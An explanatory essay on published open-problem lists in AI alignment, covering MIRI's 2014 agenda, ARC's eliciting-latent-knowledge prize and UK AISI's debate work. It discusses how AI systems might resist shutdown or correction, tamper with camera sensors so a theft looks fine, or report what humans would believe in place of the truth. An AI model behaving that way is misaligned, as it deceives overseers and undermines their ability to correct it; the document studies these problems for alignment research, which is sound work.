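# Published open-problem lists as a way to direct theorists toward AI alignment

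## What is a published open-problem list, and why do alignment researchers write them?

An open-problem list is a published set of unsolved questions that its authors hope other researchers will work on. Mathematicians have written such lists for more than a century. Since 2014, AI safety organisations have done the same, mainly to interest mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists in AI alignment. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, published a research agenda in 2014. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), another non-profit, ran a prize contest in early 2022, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the British government, published a set of problems in 2025.

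### Alignment and the work of a theorist

Alignment means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Developers train large AI models, partly by rewarding outputs they judge to be good, rather than writing out their behaviour rule by rule. This can go wrong in at least two ways. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, distinguish reward misspecification, where the reward does not match what the developers wanted, from goal misgeneralisation, where the system follows some other objective in unfamiliar situations. Both get harder to catch as systems improve, just as a teacher marking the work of someone far more able may end up rewarding whatever looks right. Researchers disagree about how likely seriously misaligned systems are. Buhl and colleagues take no position on this, but ask how a developer could show that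 a particular system is not seriously misaligned.

A theorist approaches such questions with definitions and proofs. For example, debate is a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue about a question, a human judge picks the winner, and the developers reward the winning system. Theorists have proved that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, play perfectly, and can cross-examine each other, a judge with modest computing time can settle any question in a class called NEXP, which includes questions whose proofs would be far too long for the judge to read. Real systems have limited computing power, and whether debate works for them is still an open problem, as Buhl and colleagues note.

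One reason to want proofs about AI systems, given in the UK AISI alignment team's May 2025 agenda, is that tests on today's models may be too weak as evidence about safety. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview*, from December 2014, gives the related reason that a system must do more than seem to meet the requirements, and people must also understand why their confidence in it is justified. UK AISI does not think proofs are enough either. It wants theory, experiments and engineering to inform one another, and it sees no use in a theoretical scheme that nobody can run efficiently.

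In mathematics, a good open problem is an unanswered question that is precise enough for experts to agree when someone has answered it, such as "Is every even number above two the sum of two primes?" The question "How do we make AI safe?" is too vague to meet that standard, so much of the work behind an alignment list goes into turning it into precise questions. That work is often unfinished when the list is published. UK AISI acknowledged that many of the problems on its own list were "not concrete enough to work on yet".

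### Hilbert's problems and Erdős's problems

The best-known list in mathematics is David Hilbert's. On 8 August 1900 he presented ten problems to the International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris, and he later published all 23. He offered no money, but a solver could expect fame. Paul Cohen, for example, won the Fields Medal in 1966 for his work on the first problem.

The fate of Hilbert's problems depended a good deal on how precisely he had stated them. Max Dehn settled the third, about cutting up solids of equal volume, the year Hilbert posed it. The fourth, about geometries in which straight lines are the shortest paths, is so vague that mathematicians cannot say whether anyone has solved it. Josip Plemelj answered yes to the 21st, on differential equations, in 1908 under one reading, and Andrei Bolibrukh answered no in 1989 under a stricter one. In the tenth, Hilbert asked for a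 procedure to decide whether a polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such procedure exists, and mathematicians accept that as a solution.

Hilbert's eighth problem includes the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. It remained open until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, of the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The organisations behind Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a $1 million prize for solving the problem.

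Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, offered his own money for solutions to hundreds of problems, from $25 to thousands of dollars depending on how hard he thought they were, according to Quanta Magazine's *Cash for Math* (2017). In 1974 he paid Endre Szemerédi $1,000. Five mathematicians later shared $10,000 for results on the gaps between primes, half of which came from Ronald Graham, the friend who looked after Erdős's fund. Few prizes were claimed. Graham and Fan Chung published a book of about 200 of the graph-theory problems in 1998, and by 2017 they had paid out on three.

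*Erdős problems in the AI era* (Willems) counts 1,221 problems in the database that Thomas Bloom and Terence Tao maintain. As of 17 October 2026, 576 were resolved, including 139 conjectures that turned out to be false. Eleven problems still have ambiguous statements.

### What authors use a list for

Together, the problem lists of Hilbert and Erdős show that a list can give newcomers an entry point, signal which questions matter, offer payment for work, and define what counts as an answer. Alignment organisations emphasise these purposes to different degrees.

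Open-problem lists can help newcomers, who usually cannot tell what others have already tried. UCSD's website *Erdös' Problems on Graphs* gives the history, progress and references for each of Erdős's graph problems. On its page for *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the later name of its 2014 agenda, MIRI offers the open problems as a guide for "researchers eager to do early work" and includes an annotated bibliography. ARC said in its contest announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, that a major purpose was to support people who were coming to understand the problem well enough to contribute. It offered money even for promising ideas that its own researchers had already considered.

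A list signals which problems its authors think matter. Hilbert ended his with a general call for work on the calculus of variations because he thought mathematicians undervalued it. Soares and Fallenstein defended the topics in MIRI's 2014 agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, as "tractable, uncrowded, and focused". UK AISI worries that researchers who cannot see how the field's questions depend on one another will end up working on whatever is theoretically appealing or easy to test. The value of the signal depends on the authors' judgement. One reader who replied to UK AISI's agenda did not expect debate to work out, but thought the subproblems it had led to would be broadly useful anyway.

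Sponsors can pay for work on open problems with a prize after an answer or a grant before it. A prize costs the sponsor little if nobody succeeds, but the solver carries the risk. A grant moves that risk to the funder and lets an academic put other work aside. Prizes have a mixed record in alignment. An earlier contest, the AI Alignment Prize, drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries over its four rounds. The Alignment Forum's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, which reports these figures, attributes part of the trouble to a lack of prestige and to the hours the organisers had to spend. Hilbert's list had prestige but offered no money.

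A list's acceptance test is the rule for deciding whether a proposed solution counts. The Combinatorics Foundation's *Erdős Problems* allows a reward claim only if Erdős offered the reward in a publication of his own and the solver published the solution in a reputable peer-reviewed journal. Even then, the Foundation may pay all, part or none of the reward. Deciding can be hard even when a problem is stated exactly. When a new result came very close to proving a conjecture that carried a $500 reward, Graham told Quanta Magazine that he would like to reward it but that it was "hard to know where to draw the line".

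Computers can now do part of the refereeing. Alpöge's proof runs to about 17 million lines of code, more than any person could read, and Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that the reasoning follows without gaps from basic logical axioms, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. This works only for problems that someone has stated in a formal language. Nobody has yet done that for "Is this AI system honest?", and UK AISI lists formalising honesty among its open problems.

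### Three terms that the lists depend on

A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, the argument for an office lift might be that it carries at most eight people, that the cable can hold many times their weight, that a brake grips the rails if the cable snaps, and that an engineer inspects both every year. A certificate or logbook supports each claim, so if the brake certificate is missing, anyone can see which claim lacks evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) recounts that the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965 and that many other industries have since adopted it.

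Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong alignment argument of the kind they outline, so they wrote a safety case sketch, an incomplete case that marks which claims still lack support. Each unsupported claim is a candidate for a list of open problems. UK AISI similarly described the goal of its early sketches as mapping uncertainties and open problems, without expecting high confidence.

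Feakins and colleagues object that alignment researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without much of the practice behind it. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, with testing only one step among many, whereas alignment safety cases concentrate on deployment. If they are right, a list drawn from such cases could miss questions about how developers should build a system. The debate sketch avoids part of this criticism because its central evidence is theory about how developers train the system, but it covers little of the rest of the system's life.

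An **asymptotic guarantee** is a proof that a property holds if a process is given enough resources, without specifying how much is enough. For example, one can prove that repeated shuffling brings a deck of cards as close to random order as desired, without establishing whether that takes seven shuffles or seven thousand. For an AI system, the resources would be things like training time, network size and the quality of human feedback. UK AISI chose such guarantees as a middle way between testing and full formal verification, which may be too hard to achieve.

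The guarantees also leave some room for error, since UK AISI expects them to give a success rate of 1 − ε, for some small ε. If ε is 0.001, a system that answers 10,000 questions gets about ten wrong. Ten random errors may be tolerable, but a sufficiently capable system that could control where its errors fell might place all ten where they did the most damage. Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict their argument to low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can do only a little harm.

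Under the **worst-case standard**, a method fails if anyone can describe one plausible case in which it fails. People judge padlocks this way: a lock is bad if a strip of metal from a drinks can will open it, however few passers-by could do so. ARC applied the standard to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI model to report truthfully what it knows even where humans cannot check. For every training strategy they had thought of, ARC's researchers could describe a case in which the model would give plainly bad answers despite knowing better, though they conceded that such cases might never come up in practice.

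Under this standard, a critic can refute an idea on paper without training a model. However, the standard may also rule out methods that would have worked well enough on real systems. Passing it is provisional, because ARC was looking for a strategy for which its researchers could think of no counterexample, which is weaker than a proof that none exists.

### The three lists side by side

| List | Date | Author | Form | Money offered | Acceptance test |
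|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's technical agenda | December 2014 | Soares and Fallenstein | Overview paper with six supporting papers | None announced | None announced |
| ELK prize | January–February 2022 | ARC | Contest on a single problem, with a report and a set of known counterexamples | $5,000 to $50,000 for a winning proposal | The proposal must handle every published counterexample, so that only a new one could break it; ARC has the final say |
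| UK theory problems | May 2025 | UK AISI | Problems from the debate safety case sketch | Grants, no prizes | No general rule; an answer should help to close a gap in the sketch |

The grants come largely through The Alignment Project, an international fund of over £15 million that UK AISI backs together with other governments, companies and philanthropic funders. Only ARC combined money with an explicit test. A sponsor who promises a prize needs such a test to decide which answers earn it. Grant-makers choose among proposals before anyone has an answer, so they can define success much more loosely.

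### Outsiders drawn and results used

The lists can be compared by how many outside mathematicians they drew and how many usable results they led to. "Outside mathematicians" here means mathematicians or theoretical computer scientists who were not working on alignment when the list appeared. UK AISI explicitly aimed to attract them, and planned to find researchers with relevant expertise outside alignment and fund them. A usable result is one that a later alignment argument, method or experiment relies on.

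People are easier to count because contest entries, grants and papers come with names and dates, and anyone can look up what a person worked on before. ARC reported receiving 197 proposals, but some of the entrants may already have been working on alignment, so counting the outsiders would require checking the entrants' backgrounds.

A usable result takes longer to recognise, because somebody else has to build on it first. Szemerédi's Abel Prize came decades after his $1,000 prize. Citations are a poor early sign of use, since authors cite plenty of work they do not rely on. A correct result can also go unused because another part of the argument is missing. In the debate sketch, for example, a theorist might prove that any system which plays the debate game nearly perfectly makes few mistakes. A developer could not base a safety case on that proof until someone also showed that training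 produces such a player, and Buhl and colleagues say they do not currently know how to get robust evidence of that.

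## What did MIRI ask theorists to solve in 2014, and what was solved?

MIRI's agenda is the oldest of the three lists, so theorists have had more than a decade to solve its problems and build on the solutions. Soares and Fallenstein set out fourteen technical problems and one philosophical problem across six research topics. Two of the technical problems, both about assigning probabilities to unsettled mathematical claims, now have a theoretical solution. A few others have partial solutions, and the rest were still open when MIRI stopped working on them.

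### The kind of answer MIRI wanted

Soares and Fallenstein considered a future system that surpasses people in nearly every field. They expected that almost any goal would give such a system a reason to gather resources and resist anyone who tried to change it. They drew three challenges from this: how to build an agent (a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals) that reliably pursues the goals its designers give it, how to state good goals formally, and how to make the agent cooperate while its designers correct their mistakes. Four of the six topics belong to the first challenge because it offered the most questions that people could start on immediately.

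Nobody knew what such a system would look like, so Soares and Fallenstein wanted theory that would apply to almost any design. They used chess to explain the idea. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, since nothing in a position dictates the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a perfect player, which would follow every possible line of play to its end and then work backwards to the best move. No computer can search this whole tree of moves, but someone who understands it can judge whether a shortcut is sensible, such as looking ten moves ahead and estimating who is winning. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of general intelligence, even if nobody could run it.

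In *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda*, Soares (2015) counted a formal solution that needs unlimited computing power as clear progress if nobody had previously known how to solve the problem even with that much. An impractical solution could therefore be what MIRI had asked for.

### Six topics and a problem from each

The topic of realistic world-models starts from the fact that an AI system is part of the world it acts on. In the standard theory of ideal prediction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, the predictor is outside its environment, receives one bit at a time and guesses the next. MIRI wanted a version for a predictor that its own environment contains and computes, a problem it called naturalized induction. It also posed the ontology identification problem. Suppose the designers want a machine to produce as much diamond as possible, and they define diamond as a certain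 arrangement of carbon atoms. If the machine comes to model the world in terms of quantum physics, with no atoms among its basic objects, the problem is to identify what in the model counts as diamond.

Decision theory is the study of which action is best, and MIRI's example was the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. If a program plays against an exact copy of itself and treats the copy's choice as fixed, it will betray, and so will the copy. But the copy always makes the same choice, so cooperating would have been better for both. To take this into account, the program must work out what other programs would do if it chose an action that it will not in fact choose. MIRI called this the problem of logical counterfactuals. It did not know how to treat a copy written in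 a different programming language, or one that matches the original only 98% of the time.

Logical uncertainty arises when someone knows all the relevant facts but has not worked out what follows from them. Soares and Fallenstein imagined a box containing a machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. A person can have the machine's full plans and still not know which chute the ball will come out of, because the mechanism is too complicated to trace. One problem MIRI posed was to find satisfactory starting probabilities for mathematical claims, such that a reasoner with limited time could approximate those probabilities.

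The fourth topic, Vingean reflection, is about what could justify an AI system in trusting a more capable successor that it builds. The system cannot check every decision the successor will make, because if it could, the successor would be no smarter. The topic is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict the behaviour of something smarter than they are. The most technical form of the problem, the Löbian obstacle, concerns systems that reason by formal proof.

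Error tolerance covers the designers' own mistakes. The toy version is the shutdown problem, which is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it any reason to cause or prevent the pressing. An agent has a reason to prevent the pressing if it gains more from working than from shutting down, and a reason to press the button itself if it gains more from shutting down. Stuart Armstrong had proposed utility indifference, which tries to balance the two, but Soares and Fallenstein considered it only a partial solution.

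Value specification, the last topic, is the problem of giving a system the right goals. Suppose designers train a system on scenes of happy people, labeled good, and scenes of suffering people, labeled bad. The simplest rule that fits might be "make human-shaped things that look happy", which the system could satisfy by making animated dolls. MIRI asked for methods that detect when training examples are ambiguous in this way, so that the system can ask its operators what they meant.

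### Why these problems

Soares and Fallenstein gave four reasons for choosing these problems. The problems were tractable, meaning concrete enough for someone to make progress immediately. They were uncrowded. Soares and Fallenstein left out program verification, which they thought crucial, because an active community already worked on it. The problems focused on alignment rather than on making systems more intelligent. And people could not safely delegate them to future AI systems. Designers could leave computer vision to a capable system, which would have its own reasons to improve its sight, but they could hardly rely on a system with a motive to deceive them to remove that motive.

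The claim of focus is the weakest of the four. The authors acknowledged that some people thought decision theory and logical uncertainty sounded like general AI theory, and that progress on them might help anyone build intelligent systems. They replied that it would help alignment much more, since a developer might build a powerful system out of heuristics that nobody understands but would be unlikely to align one that way. Soares left focus out when he listed the reasons in March 2015.

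A lack of researchers can also be a sign that a topic is hard to make progress on, since it may have few because nobody can say what an answer would look like. Soares and Fallenstein admitted that, for starting probabilities for mathematics, it was unclear which properties were desirable and which were even possible. Some early readers doubted that theory of this kind could get far without working systems to study.

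When MIRI later revised and renamed the agenda, all fourteen technical problems stayed, with almost identical wording. What changed was the argument around them.

| | 2014 text | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of superintelligence | Likely, "barring catastrophe" | Follows if progress continues |
| Reasons for the choice | At the end | In the introduction |
| Effect on designing aligned systems | "Drastically easier" | "Markedly easier" |
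| Chance of full solutions | Not discussed | "Less clear" than the chance of early progress |
| Risk that the work proves irrelevant | A short section of its own | One sentence |
| Name of the sixth topic | The value learning problem | Value specification |

A theorist choosing a problem from the revised version would have found the same questions with a more modest promise attached.

### A probability for a digit of pi

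Someone who has not computed the 87,653rd decimal digit of π should presumably put the chance that it is a 7 at about 10%. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, and in logic any statement implies a mathematical truth. A consistent reasoner must then be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument means the probability must be zero.

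In 2016 five MIRI researchers proposed a way to model a reasoner who is uncertain about mathematical claims. MIRI had not announced how it would judge solutions to its problems, and *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) described uncertainty about what would count as a satisfactory solution as a major obstacle. The researchers began by collecting properties that earlier writers had wanted. For example, about 80% of the claims a good reasoner rates at 80% should turn out true, and the reasoner should never be certain of a mathematical claim without a proof.

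They then looked to an old argument about betting for a single condition that would imply the other properties. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had defended the ordinary rules of probability by showing that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a combination of bets that loses money whatever happens. This standard is too strict for mathematics, because a bookmaker who knows a theorem you do not can take your money. Garrabrant and colleagues relaxed it by considering only bettors with limited computing time.

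Their definition has four parts:

- **Prices.** Each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 on every sentence of a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents expresses a probability of 10%. The price of sentence φ on day n is Pₙ(φ).
- **Proofs.** A slow process publishes a growing stock of theorems. Dₙ is the stock on day n, for example all theorems of ordinary arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
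- **Traders.** A trader is a program that buys and sells shares at each day's prices. Its running time on day n may grow no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n³. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices, so it may buy less and less as a price rises but may not jump from buying to selling.
- **Exploitation.** On day n, consider every way of marking sentences true or false that does not yet contradict Dₙ, and work out the trader's net worth under each. The trader exploits the market if, over all days, these values never fall below some fixed floor but rise above any ceiling.

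A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a logical inductor.

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If a proof appears on day 100, the trader has spent about $50 on shares that are now worth $100. After that it gains another 50 cents every day without limit, so it exploits the market. To avoid this, the price has to approach $1.

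Garrabrant and colleagues use digits of π that nobody can calculate in time. They choose the positions with the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that Ack(4, 4) has too many digits to write down. Let φₙ be the sentence "the Ack(n, n)th decimal digit of π is a 7". The sentence is easy to write down, but working out whether it is true takes a very long time. Suppose the market keeps pricing these sentences at 30 cents. A trader that sells a share receives 30 cents and pays out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents. It cannot sell one every day, because its worst-case losses would grow while the digits remained unknown. But it can keep its stakes small, wait for old bets to settle and sell again, and over time its profit grows without limit. If the price stays at 5 cents, a trader can profit in the same way by buying.

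The theorem is that if the sentences are pseudorandom with frequency p, then Pₙ(φₙ) gets arbitrarily close to p as n grows. Here p is 0.1. "Pseudorandom" means that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a subsequence in which 7s are more or less common than in the rest. Nobody has proved this about the digits of π, so the 10% figure rests on a plausible assumption. Each price still goes to 0 or 1 eventually, once a proof settles the digit.

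### What else follows, and why the algorithm is impractical

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable market of this kind exists for any process that publishes theorems, and gave an algorithm for it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account published a year later, lists twelve desirable properties. The researchers had designed logical inductors to have only two of them, that a computer can calculate the probabilities and that no efficient bettor can exploit them, and the other ten followed from these.

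The proofs mostly describe a trader that would get rich if the property failed. For example, a logical inductor's price for any sentence eventually settles down. If it swung for ever between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40, sell at 60 and repeat. By a similar argument, the market comes to give theorems high prices before anyone proves them. Suppose an efficient program prints theorems with longer and longer proofs. The price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, even if its proof will not appear for centuries, because otherwise a trader could buy the cheap shares and wait. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's conjectures after checking enough of them, though he could not verify the later ones.

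These results answer two of the agenda's problems fairly directly. Soares and Fallenstein had suggested that a limited reasoner could treat any assignment of truth and falsehood to statements as possible until it finds a contradiction. The definition of exploitation uses these assignments. They had also asked for starting probabilities that a limited reasoner could approximate. A logical inductor's prices converge to a fully consistent set of probabilities over mathematics, and a computer can calculate each day's prices.

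"Logical Induction" describes its algorithm as "ultimately impractical". The algorithm pools the orders of a growing number of trading programs and searches each day for prices at which the pool has almost nothing to gain, which takes enormous amounts of computing. It also does not decide what is worth thinking about, so a person who needed the probability of one claim could not direct the computation there.

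The guarantees are also asymptotic, with poor bounds on how long convergence takes. The criterion depends only on what happens in the long run, so someone could replace the first billion days of prices with nonsense and still have a logical inductor. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a sensible price for the 87,653rd digit on any particular day, and a developer who wanted to rely on a system's probabilities by a given date would need a different result.

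Garrabrant and colleagues argue that such a theory still helps because practical systems will use approximations, and scientists will find it easier to make these reliable if they can relate them to an algorithm that they know behaves well. This is the same argument as the one about chess, and it is reasonable, but it depends on someone working out the approximation. Shannon's tree was useful because programmers could write programs that searched only part of it.

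### Trusting a successor: the obstacle from Löb's theorem

Suppose a system A is deciding whether to build a more capable system B, which uses the same logic as A and acts only when it has proved that the action is safe. To conclude that whatever B does is safe, A must trust that whatever B proves is true. Because they share a logic, A must therefore accept, for every claim φ, that if a proof of φ exists then φ is true.

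In 1955 Martin Löb proved that a system of this kind can establish "if I can prove φ, then φ" only for claims φ that it can already prove. For example, a system that proves "if I can prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" can also prove that 0 = 1, so its proofs are worthless. A therefore cannot justify its trust in B this way, even though B's logic is as good as its own. Soares and Fallenstein reported partial solutions in toy models, and warned that the difficulty carried over into early attempts to use probabilities instead of proofs.

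Logical induction reduces the obstacle by replacing proof with high confidence. The natural condition is that if you learn your future self will give a claim a probability above p, you should give it at least p now. This fails for a sentence such as "my future probability for this sentence will be below p". If you learn that the future probability is above p, you know the sentence is false, so your probability should drop to about zero.

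The difficulty comes from knowing the future probability too exactly. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore give the present reasoner a slightly blurred view of its later beliefs, which makes the cut-off at p gradual, and prove that a logical inductor then comes to trust its future beliefs. The continuity rule for traders has the same effect on self-referring sentences about the present. For example, the price of the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents" converges to 50 cents.

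The theorem partly addresses the original problem, but it concerns a reasoner's trust in its own later beliefs, whereas MIRI had asked about trust in other agents that reason in a similar way. MIRI had also asked for very high confidence, because a system might decide only once whether to create a successor, and a guarantee that holds in the long run gives limited assurance about a single decision.

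### Reflective oracles

A related difficulty appears when several agents try to predict each other. Classical game theory starts with a list of players and treats them as a special kind of object. MIRI's researchers wanted a theory in which other agents are part of the environment. In such a theory, an agent has to predict programs as powerful as itself that are also predicting it.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, dealt with this by supposing that every program can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could. The questions have the form "Is the probability that program T outputs 1 greater than p?", and T may consult the same oracle. This seems to create a paradox, because T could ask whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half and then do the opposite, making either definite answer wrong.

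The solution is to let the oracle answer at random when the probability is exactly p. If it answers "yes" and "no" half the time each, T outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, which is the case where random answers are allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues showed that agents using such an oracle, each choosing the action with the best expected consequences, will play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. The oracle provides the randomness that game theory needs for mixed strategies, such as bluffing in poker.

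Nobody can build a perfect oracle of this kind, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. This means a program could keep revising its guess at each answer until the guess stopped changing, although no one watching could be sure the guess was final.

### What was solved and what was left

| Problem | State | Best result, and what is missing |
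|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for mathematical claims (two problems) | Solved on paper | Logical induction; too costly to run, and guaranteed only in the long run |
| Löbian obstacle | Partly solved | A logical inductor trusts its own later beliefs, but the theorem does not cover other agents |
| Naturalized induction | Partly solved | Reflective oracles allow environments that contain equally powerful agents, but nobody can run one exactly |
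| Shutdown problem | Partly solved by 2014 | Utility indifference, which the agenda's authors found unsatisfactory |
| Ambiguity identification | Open | Restated in 2016 for machine-learning systems |
| Logical counterfactuals | Open | Unclear whether logical inductors reason well about impossible cases |
| Ontology identification | Open | No general method |

"Solved" is generous even in the first row, since Garrabrant and colleagues claimed only a partial solution to the wider problem of managing logical uncertainty. The best answers came largely from inside MIRI. Five MIRI researchers wrote *Logical Induction*, although they credited help from people who had attended MIRI's summer programme. *Reflective Oracles* had three authors, and only Paul Christiano, who was then at UC Berkeley and later founded ARC, worked outside MIRI.

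By 2016 some of MIRI's researchers were writing a second list. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, described eight problems for systems that learn from data, as modern AI does. It kept the agenda's interest in goals and human error but left the largest part, the theory of reliable agents, as a separate programme. For example, it recast ambiguity identification as a problem about classifiers, programs that sort data into categories. In a well-known parable, an army trains a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, then discovers that it has only learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. A better system would detect that it had no pictures of Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask for help.

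The new list was closer to working systems, but its standard was still very demanding. Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees that, for example, a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period. The UK agenda of 2025 is less demanding because it allows a small rate of error.

### Outside verdicts and MIRI's change of course

Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, commissioned outside reviews of several MIRI papers in 2016. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on the agenda, and that the agenda had less potential to reduce risk than other research it could support, but still gave MIRI $500,000. In 2017, after *Logical Induction* had appeared, it committed $3.75 million over three years, partly because a machine-learning researcher it rated highly had reviewed that work very favourably. This suggests that logical induction changed at least one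 sceptical funder's view of what MIRI could produce. However, one expert's favourable review is weak evidence of the work's value, and a paper can be excellent mathematics without making any AI system safer.

MIRI itself moved away from the list. In November 2018 it announced new lines of research whose results it would keep private by default, and in 2020 it reported that this research had largely failed to meet its hopes. In 2024 it turned mainly to policy and public communication, and parted with the team that had continued the agent-foundations work. Nobody had shown the unsolved problems to be hopeless by then, but MIRI no longer has a team to develop any solutions that theorists publish.

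There are few recorded uses of these results. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* built on reflective oracles within a year or so, using them in its central construction, which concerns agents that learn while other agents learn around them. It contributes to the theory of learning agents but does not show that a particular system is safe. Nobody appears to have based a training method or a safety case on logical induction. The debate safety case sketch of 2025 draws on computational complexity theory, which has always had many researchers.

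## What did the eliciting latent knowledge prize ask for, and what did 197 proposals yield?

ARC's list had a single problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described it in December 2021, and ARC began offering money for proposals the following month. ARC awarded $274,000 in total, and the problem was still open when the prize ended.

Eliciting latent knowledge is closely related to ontology identification, MIRI's question about how a machine could find diamonds in a model of the world that has no atoms. Christiano and colleagues credit MIRI's researchers with caring about the problem long before they did, but they asked for less than MIRI had. They wanted honest answers to plain questions, such as whether a diamond is still in a room. They did not mind what a system would say when people might disagree about the answer, for example about whether a strawberry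 that a machine assembled from scratch is really a strawberry.

### The vault and the two reporters

Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and traps. Its core is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system uses the predictor to compare many sequences, then carries out the one whose predicted footage looks best by human standards. Many sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage. If a sequence ends with the diamond stolen and a photograph of it fixed in front of the lens, the footage still looks good.

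The predictor must somehow take the photograph into account to predict that footage correctly. Christiano and colleagues mean roughly this when they say the predictor "knows" about the tampering. They have no formal definition of knowledge and rely on cases that nobody would dispute.

They proposed adding a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. If the reporter answered "no" to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", people could reject that sequence of actions without understanding how the theft worked.

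The developers have to train the reporter on questions whose answers they know. They might put a weak AI system whose attempts at tampering are easy to spot in charge of the vault, and label what happened. They would then hope the reporter also answered truthfully in harder cases. But two different reporters would do perfectly on this training. The direct translator finds the part of the predictor's state that corresponds to the diamond and reports what is there. The human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted footage would conclude and gives that answer.

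| What happens in the vault | Used in training? | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a photograph with visible edges | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect photograph | No | No | Yes |

The reporters differ only in the last row, which the developers cannot label because the photograph would fool them too. Any labelling mistakes the developers make in the other rows favour the human simulator because, unlike the direct translator, it copies human mistakes.

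### How a penalty on complexity can choose the wrong one

One natural response is to prefer the simpler reporter. Developers often do this by adding a size penalty to the training score, so that training minimises the number of wrong answers plus, say, 0.001 for every number needed to specify the reporter. The human simulator has to contain an account of how people reason about vaults, whereas the direct translator only has to find the relevant information.

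Suppose, using invented figures, that it takes 1,000 numbers to describe how people reason and 200 to specify which parts of a small predictor's state represent the diamond. Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so the human simulator scores 1.0 and the direct translator 0.2. Training keeps the direct translator because its score is lower, as the developers hoped.

Now suppose the developers switch to a much larger predictor that keeps track of individual atoms. Picking out a diamond among the atoms takes 50,000 numbers, so the direct translator scores 50. The human simulator still scores 1.0, because people reason as they did before. Training now picks the human simulator. More training questions of the same kind would not help, since both reporters would answer them all correctly.

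Christiano and colleagues gave a more exact version in the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that change according to three fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they think in terms of objects, such as one called an E, which has 13 cells and moves in a straight line at a fixed speed. A direct translator must store the pattern of cells that makes up an object, and the length of that pattern is proportional to the number of cells. The human simulator uses a description of how the object behaves, which grows more slowly, so it may be simpler if the objects are large enough. It may also be faster, because the direct translator has to check every cell in the pattern, so limiting computing time can also fail to favor the direct translator.

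### The game of builder and breaker

ARC's researchers test ideas by playing a game. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works. The builder says which reporter the strategy ought to produce there, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it could produce instead. The builder can reply that the breaker's world is inconsistent, or that training would not lead to the bad reporter. If the reply fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

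Under the worst-case standard, the breaker must show that the bad answer is plainly wrong and that the system understands the question and knows that the answer is wrong, but not that the imagined world is likely. Christiano and colleagues usually assume that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram of linked facts with probabilities attached. They know that real networks are messier, but the case is plausible enough because a predictor could work like this at least some of the time.

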